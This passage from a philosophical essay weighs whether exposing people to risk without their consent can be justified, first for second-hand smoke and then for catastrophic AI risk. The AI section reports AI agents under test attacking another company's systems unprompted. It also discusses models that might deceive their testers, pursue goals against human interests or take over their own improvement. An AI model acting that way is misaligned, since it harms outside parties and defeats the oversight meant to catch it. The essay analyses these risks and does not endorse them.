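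Lawsuits achieved less than legislation. Non-smoking flight attendants sued the cigarette companies in 1991, and in 1997 the companies settled by paying $300 million for medical research. The attendants kept the right to sue individually, but each still had to prove causation, as the obesity plaintiffs did. On Hirayama's figure for heavy smokers' wives, the probability that smoke caused a given illness is 52%, just enough to win. If smoke raises the risk by 28%, the probability is 22%, so a plaintiff would lose even though she had not accepted the risk.

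### Had the non-smokers agreed?

A smoker can consent to risks to his own health, but he cannot waive a claim that belongs to his wife. All three views of the personal-choice argument accept this. Mill limited his principle to conduct that harms nobody else. Critics who require valid consent will find that people exposed to second-hand smoke have given none. And if sellers owe duties even to willing customers, as the third view holds, they owe at least as much to other people.

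Some defenders of personal choice reply that many non-smokers chose their exposure, because a barman takes the job and a woman marries a man she knows to smoke. The barman is like the worker in *Lamson*, who stayed near the hatchets to keep his wages. Akiba and Kinjo report that 84% of Japanese men smoked in 1966, so a Japanese woman who wanted a non-smoking husband had few to choose from, and until 1981 hardly anyone could have told her that his smoke might harm her. The reply is stronger for a customer who walks past a smoke-free bar to reach a smoky one.

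### The veto problem

If nobody can accept a risk on another person's behalf, the obvious rule is to ask everyone exposed, but this is hard to do when a risk reaches many people. Suppose a driver's trip gives each of 1,000 neighbours a one-in-a-million chance of dying. The trip causes 0.001 expected deaths, so a thousand such trips would kill about one person. (An ordinary drive is thousands of times safer.) If every neighbour could veto the trip, and each had only an independent 1% chance of refusing, all 1,000 would agree about once in 23,000 attempts. And if 999 had agreed, the last could demand a large sum for saying yes.

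Nearly everything people do puts others at some risk, so a rule against imposing risk without consent would forbid almost everything. Madeleine Hayenhjelm and Jonathan Wolff call this the problem of paralysis in their 2012 survey of the philosophical literature. In Judith Jarvis Thomson's example, lighting a gas stove creates a tiny chance of an explosion that would kill a neighbour, yet nobody thinks the cook needs the neighbour's permission.

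One way to justify exposing people to risk without their permission is to say that they have a right not to be harmed but no right against mere risk. On this view, a man who points a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger on an empty chamber has violated no right. Another way is to add up everyone's gains and losses and allow the risk if the total is positive. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia article, objects that this method treats risking someone else's life for some advantage as morally the same as risking your own for the same advantage. The method would also let the pleasure of enough smokers outweigh a barman's cancer. Philosophers have therefore looked for other conditions that could justify a risk without everyone's permission.

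### Paying for the risk

In 1997 David McCarthy defended a right against being put at risk, but argued that others may sometimes override it if they pay compensation. If we value a life at $10 million, close to the figure American agencies use, a one-in-a-million risk of death is worth $10. A driver who imposes that risk on each of 1,000 neighbours could pay them $10 each, or $10,000 in all, before every trip. He could instead pay $10 million after the one trip in a thousand that kills someone, which costs the same on average and avoids many small payments. Compulsory car insurance works roughly this way. Endörfer thinks compensation is likely to be very important in any compromise between banning useful but risky activities and allowing them.

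Compensation paid after the harm cannot reach a victim who has died. Her family gets the money, and no sum would have persuaded most people to accept certain death. Robert Nozick pointed out in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that if people may do anything to us so long as they pay for the damage, everyone lives in fear, and those who escape injury receive nothing for having been afraid. Compensation also requires someone to trace the harm to its source. That is usually possible after a car crash, but a barman with lung cancer cannot identify the customers whose smoke caused it. Sune Holm, in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, concludes that compensation has serious practical problems. A tax on every cigarette, paid into a fund for sick non-smokers, would avoid some of them, though it would pay many people whose illness had another cause.

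### Risks in exchange

Most of the driver's neighbours also drive. They put him at about the same risk as he puts them, and they all benefit from being able to travel. Hansson (2003) builds on this idea in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*. He starts from a right not to be exposed to risk, but holds that it can be overridden when the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. In 1972, the American law professor George Fletcher proposed a related rule for lawsuits, under which victims could recover damages for harm from risks greater than, or different in kind from, those they imposed on others.

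Second-hand smoke fails this test because the non-smoker breathes the smoker's smoke and imposes no similar risk in return. The smoker might answer that the non-smoker puts him at risk by driving past his house every morning. The result therefore depends heavily on which risks we group together. The non-smoker plainly loses if we count only smoke, but if we count every risk that people in a town impose on each other, almost any single danger could be excused by the benefits of the rest.

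The test is also little help in judging risks to people who share the dangers of traffic but not its benefits, such as a child who lives beside a motorway. A system has to do more than leave someone better off than they would be without it. The child might be better off in a town with cars and no speed limits than in a town without cars, and could still reasonably complain about the missing speed limits.

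### What people would agree to

Another approach is to consider whether the neighbours would have reason to agree to the risk, even if they never did. Under Scanlon's moral theory, for example, imposing a risk is acceptable only if no one could reasonably reject the principle that permits it. Whether anyone could do so depends on whether their complaints are judged before or after the trip. Before the trip, each neighbour faces a one-in-a-million chance of death and gains from a general freedom to drive, so none has a strong complaint. After a fatal trip, one neighbour is dead, and her complaint far outweighs any inconvenience to the driver of staying at home.

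Both versions have problems. If we judge beforehand, we could expose a million people to a one-in-a-million risk of death to make a product slightly cheaper, although we expect one of them to die. We would never allow this if we knew who she was, and it seems odd that not knowing should make the difference. If we judge afterwards, we avoid this result but seem to forbid driving, air travel and most building work, since each will kill somebody. Holm argues in *The Luckless and the Doomed* (2018) that judging afterwards is still defensible, but accepts that its supporters need to answer this second problem.

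A more basic objection is that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, as the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin pointed out. If the neighbour would have had good reason to agree, that may show that the driver acted reasonably, but it does not show that the neighbour gave up anything.

### A share in deciding

The previous approaches leave the philosopher or the driver to work out what is fair. Another approach is to give the people exposed some power over the decision, without giving each of them a veto. Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, begins by asking who bears a risk, who benefits from it and who decides about it, and then looks for troubling combinations. In a smoky bar or a smoker's home, the answers are quite different for different people.

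| Person | Exposed to the smoke | Benefits | Decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoker | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bar owner | When present | Yes, from sales | Yes |
| Barman | Yes, every shift | Yes, from wages | Hardly |
| Smoker's child | Yes | No | No |

Children's exposure is the hardest to defend. A vote on smoke-free laws gives a barman some influence, but children have no vote, and a majority can outvote the people in danger. Even a majority may not protect itself. Hirayama reported that 73% of Japanese men and 15% of women smoked, so most adults were non-smokers, yet smoke still reached their homes and workplaces. Companies can also influence a vote by spending money to make the danger look doubtful, as the cigarette industry did after 1981.

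### How large a risk

Perhaps people have no claim against very small risks and a firm claim against larger ones. This would explain why the cook may light her stove. By Hirayama's figures, a heavy smoker's wife ran an extra lung cancer risk of 94 in a million a year. If the true increase was only 28%, her extra risk was still about 24 in a million a year, far above the one in a million that each neighbour faces from the driver's trip. A limit somewhere between the cook's risk and the heavy smoker's would give sensible answers in these cases, but Holm objects that nobody has adequately explained where it should fall or why.

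A limit on the risk that each driver or company may impose on any one person also fails to control the total risk. If the limit is one in a million and 1,000 drivers each impose that risk on their neighbours, each neighbour faces a risk of about 1 in 1,000. A company that exposes 300 million people to a one-in-a-million risk also stays within the limit, but can expect to kill 300 of them. Klaus Steigleder, a German philosopher who defends a right against risk, argues in *Risk and Rights* (2012) that the people who impose risks have rights too. On that view, the limit should depend partly on what the driver would lose by staying at home.

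Setting a limit also requires knowing the risk. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* points out that outside textbook cases with dice and coins, we very rarely know probabilities for certain. In 1975 nobody could have said whether the risk from second-hand smoke was above or below any limit. Allowing an activity until someone proves that it is too dangerous gives those who profit from it a reason to keep the proof in dispute, while stopping it until someone proves that it is safe enough would delay many harmless things.

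Hayenhjelm considers the size of the possible harm as well as its probability. In *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint*, she argues that it is wrong to impose a risk of harm greater than anyone could realistically repair. The principle is useful when probabilities are unknown, because people can often tell that a loss would be beyond repair even when they cannot say how likely it is. But death is beyond repair, and driving, cooking and building can all cause it. If the principle forbids every risk of a single death, it forbids these ordinary activities too. If it applies only to losses so great that a whole community could not recover from them, it permits driving, but a barman's objection to second-hand smoke would have to rest on some other principle.

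## Consent and catastrophic AI risk

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes death or loss of control on a very large scale. Some researchers fear that no community would recover from such a loss. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, gives the usual reasons for taking the risk seriously. Machines could become far better than people at the skills needed to take over the world, perhaps within years, and may pursue goals at people's expense unless developers manage to give them goals that fit human values. In such a catastrophe, people who had never used AI would die alongside those who used it every day.

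A company that builds advanced AI can still appeal to choice. People have eagerly adopted its products, and elected governments have heard the warnings and let the work continue. No earlier technology waited for everyone's agreement, and we would have neither railways nor vaccines if they had. The company can also point to the potential benefits. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

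### What users have agreed to

OpenAI claimed 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, about one person in seven. Their choice to use a service that answers questions and writes text did not extend to the training of later, more powerful models, which worries researchers most.

People's continued use of ChatGPT is poor evidence that they accept the risk of an AI catastrophe. A smoker who keeps smoking gives some sign that she finds the risk worth running, because she could reduce it by stopping. A ChatGPT user who closes her account faces the same chance of an AI catastrophe as before, so she could sensibly keep it even if she believed the danger was grave. Subscribers help pay for training, which may make them slightly responsible for a risk to other people, but their payments can't show that those people accepted it.

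If advanced AI had a 1% chance of killing everyone alive, the expected death toll in a world of 8.2 billion people would be 82 million, made up of about 12 million OpenAI users and 70 million other people. About a quarter of the world's people are under 15, and their consent would count for little even if they gave it.

Even a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction gives about 8,000 expected deaths, but Häggström does not treat that figure as decisive, because multiplying tiny probabilities by huge losses can lead to absurd conclusions. This worry is much weaker at a probability of 1%, since people routinely buy insurance against less likely dangers.

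AI development has already done some harm to outsiders. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Amodei, nobody had asked them to, and less severe incidents had happened elsewhere in the industry, including at Anthropic. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, so the incidents are weak evidence about the chance of a catastrophe. But the attack came from a company's own testing, not from a customer's use of a product, so no user's choice could have excused it. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

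### What developers and researchers say the risk is

Some people who build AI put the risk of catastrophe well above 1%. Amodei said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". The same year, Elon Musk, who founded xAI, put the chance of annihilation at 20%. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has said only that the risk is not zero. Among researchers, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, put the chance of human extinction within thirty years at 10% to 20%. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, has put it below 0.01%.

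Surveys give lower figures than Hinton's, though not negligible ones. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5%. Another group of researchers was asked for the probability that people's inability to control AI would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10%. The second figure should not be higher, because the first question covers every way AI could cause that outcome. The smokers who rated their risk of lung cancer above their risk of any cancer made the same mistake. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI specialist put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median among forecasters with strong records on other questions was 0.38%.

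The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne offer a way to explain such disagreements by listing four ways humanity might survive. Scientific obstacles could keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, or governments could ban the research. Failing that, powerful systems might have goals that do not lead them to destroy humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. If each way has a 50% chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the chance that all four fail is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. At 80% each, the risk falls to 0.16%, and at 30% each it rises to 24%. Moderate differences of opinion about each step therefore produce very different estimates of the overall risk.

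Sceptics question the steps themselves. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviews the unstated assumptions behind claims of existential risk. Companies also have a commercial reason to make their products sound powerful, and Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of hype. If the sceptics are right, people have little to consent to beyond AI's ordinary harms. But a sceptic would have to be very confident to conclude that the danger is as small as those we usually tolerate. For the risk to be as low as the one in a million that the driver imposes on each neighbour, each of the four ways would have to work about 97% of the time, or one of them would have to be almost certain to work.

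People can give informed consent to a risk that experts disagree about. On Feinberg's account, a patient can agree to a drug with unstudied effects if the doctor tells him they are unstudied. To consent to catastrophic AI risk, the public would similarly need to know that well-qualified people put it anywhere from less than 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 5. The heads of AI companies have been more open about the risk than cigarette makers were about cancer. But this openness weakens the companies' defence in another respect, because a company whose head puts the chance of disaster at 25% cannot say it did not foresee one.

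### Permission from governments

Governments often accept risks on their citizens' behalf. A regulator can license a nuclear power station without the consent of every neighbour, but it first examines the danger and judges it acceptable. No government has done this for the training of advanced AI.

Existing laws mostly require companies to manage the risk and disclose how they do so. Since January 2026 California has required the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents. European Union law requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the models' large-scale risks. Neither law sets an acceptable probability of catastrophe. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper, argues that states have an international obligation to regulate AI because of the threat to humanity, and criticises the rules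 of the time for dealing piecemeal with matters such as privacy and consumer safety.

In the United States, President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside evaluator, and put a board committee in charge. The companies also promised to ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

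The accord is voluntary and, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, creates no government-appointed auditor or common method of testing. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of its terms as "police yourselves". The accord gives nobody outside a company the power to stop a model, so the government permits the work only by not forbidding it.

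Permission from an elected government also covers only the people who elect it. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, and an AI catastrophe would harm people in other countries too. Häggström thinks that even Americans' democratic consent would require election campaigns centred on AI risk and voters who understood it, and he saw neither in August 2025. By October 2026 the data centres that run AI had become prominent in major midterm races, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). But voters may oppose a data centre near their town for reasons unrelated to extinction.

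### Technologies that did not wait

The point about earlier technologies is valid but incomplete. Häggström agrees that individual vetoes are unworkable. He concludes that the medical idea of informed consent does not suit engineering on this scale, but that AI companies still need collective consent from the population. Defenders of the companies would have to explain why no form of consent is necessary if individual vetoes are unworkable.

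Railways and vaccines are also imperfect precedents, because their accidents left survivors who could demand better brakes and safer batches. Häggström finds a closer one in the first nuclear explosion, in July 1945. Three physicists had considered whether it might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought this very unlikely, but in their report they still called further work on the question "highly desirable". The test went ahead and the atmosphere did not ignite. We now know that it could not have, so sceptics can fairly cite the episode as an imaginary catastrophe that worried serious people. But the people in charge did not know this at the time, so the safe outcome does not justify their decision, just as firing a revolver at a sleeping stranger is not justified if the chamber turns out to be empty.

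In 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The following year, researchers met at Asilomar, California, and agreed on safety precautions before most of the work resumed. They did not consult the public, but the episode is evidence that scientists can hold back a promising technology.

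### Paying, sharing and setting a limit

A developer without actual consent could try to meet the conditions that philosophers have proposed for imposing risks such as those of driving. Compensation is the least promising of these. At $10 million a life, paying everyone alive for a 1% risk of death would cost $820 trillion, roughly seven years of the world's economic output. By comparison, Anthropic sees a market of $30 trillion for its products, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf 2026). Valuing lives at less would reduce the bill but not make it payable. A company could insure against smaller disasters, but after an extinction nobody would be left to pay or receive the money.

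Hansson's idea of a fair exchange of risks does little better, because very few people can put the rest of humanity at risk by training an AI model. AI companies expose one another to the danger, and each may build AI partly because its rivals do, but the public has no part in that exchange. People would share the benefits of AI, but largely on terms set by the companies.

A limit on the size of the risk raises the question of who sets it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the highest chance of extinction that a person would accept from AI development his "Faust parameter", and put his own at 2%. According to Häggström, Aaronson reasoned that other dangers also threaten humanity and that AI might save us from them. His limit is still only one person's judgment. Even a 1% risk of death is about as large as the extra lung cancer risk that a heavy smoker's wife in Hirayama's study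 would face over a century.

Häggström warns that a limit on each new model, like the limit on each driver, would not control the total risk. If every release carried an independent 2% risk of extinction, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases. The risks may not be independent, since surviving several releases gives some reason to think the next one is safer, but later models may also be more capable and therefore more dangerous.

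He thinks that developers should have to prove that the risk is small before they release a model. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) likewise places the burden of proof on supporters of artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. The paper questions whether even human general intelligence has helped our species to survive. It says that caution need not mean prohibition, but in practice it could. Häggström argues that no finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will encounter, and that a capable model might deceive its testers. If he is right about present methods, no company could meet the burden of proof, and supporters of the rule would have to say what evidence they would accept.

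### What informed people might agree to

The best philosophical defence of building advanced AI is that well-informed people would agree to the risk because of what they stand to gain. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building it to dangerous surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will die without radical advances in medicine. His models suggest that people alive today should often accept even a high chance of catastrophe, although a short pause before full deployment is also optimal in many of them.

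The deaths that advanced AI might postpone could offset the 82 million expected deaths from a 1% chance of killing everyone. About 60 million people die every year. If AI could postpone a tenth of those deaths, it would take about 14 years to make up for the risk. A 75-year-old man with incurable cancer might gladly accept that risk, while a healthy 10-year-old girl has much more to lose and could wait for the cures.

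This calculation compares advanced AI with no advanced AI, but developers could also build it more slowly. On the same assumptions, a two-year delay would lead to 12 million more deaths, so the delay would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of catastrophe by about 0.15 percentage points, from 1% to 0.85%. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. If he is right, an informed person could accept advanced AI and still reasonably reject the speed at which companies are building it.

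The surgical comparison also shows that actual consent is missing. Surgeons rely on what a patient would have wanted when he is unconscious and cannot wait, but they ask him if he is awake.

### Rivals and the pace of development

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei argues that the risk of disaster from AI depends on how carefully developers train and test their models and whether they hold back the ones that look unsafe. He therefore rejects the comparison to rolling dice with fixed odds, and believes the right choices can make the risk very small. He calls stopping infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states would then build AI first, and says Anthropic can make the whole industry safer by showing rivals that responsible methods work.

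This is a better defence than users' consent, but it makes the company more responsible for the danger. If developers can make the risk very small and the public can do almost nothing about it, then developers are the cheapest cost avoiders in Calabresi's sense and should be responsible for any avoidable risk that remains.

The point about rivals resembles the reason Graham Calvert lost his case, which was that he would have ruined himself with other bookmakers anyway. Amodei makes the stronger claim that his company, Anthropic, reduces the total danger. But he concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field, so his claim holds only if the reduction outweighs the acceleration. Karpf notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he objects to letting the industry regulate itself.

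Amodei's proposals would give outsiders some control over the rules and pace of AI development, but he has already ruled out stopping it. In September he called for independent evaluators with employee-level access at every leading company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first of these. His November essay outlines legislation that would add speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He also writes that "society must have a say in how this technology is used".

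### Asking the public

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly every mental task. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that the work would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The institute complained that companies were proceeding without "broad public consent". According to the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, more than 50,000 people endorsed the statement, including five Nobel laureates. The signatories are self-selected, so they are not a representative sample of the public, but their refusal is explicit, unlike any agreement inferred from using ChatGPT.

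The institute also paid for a poll of American adults, and a comment on the forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025) quotes the results. Only 5% supported the status quo, which the pollsters described as "fast, unregulated development". About 64% thought that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. The wording probably favoured the institute's side, since few people would choose "unregulated" development over proof of safety. The 64% also combines people who would wait with people who would never build it.

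Later polls used plainer questions. The Los Angeles Times reported in October 2026 that in a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said "too fast". About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about half said the same of promoting innovation. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from September 2026, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow development rather than stop it.

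Together these polls are evidence against any claim that the American public has accepted the present pace of AI development. They do not show that Americans refuse all risk, because someone can think AI is developing too fast and still want the cures it might bring. The polls covered only the United States.

A better study would ask people about the trade-off directly. Researchers could recruit representative groups in many countries, have them hear from sceptics and worried researchers, and then ask each person the highest chance of catastrophe she would accept in return for stated benefits, at the present pace of AI development and at a slower one. To check how far the answers depend on wording, they could describe the same odds differently to randomly chosen halves of each group. If most people accepted risks as high as those developers have stated, the companies would have real support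 for saying that informed people would agree, though the minority would still not have consented. If most accepted only a much smaller risk, or only a slower pace, the companies could no longer appeal to what the public would choose.
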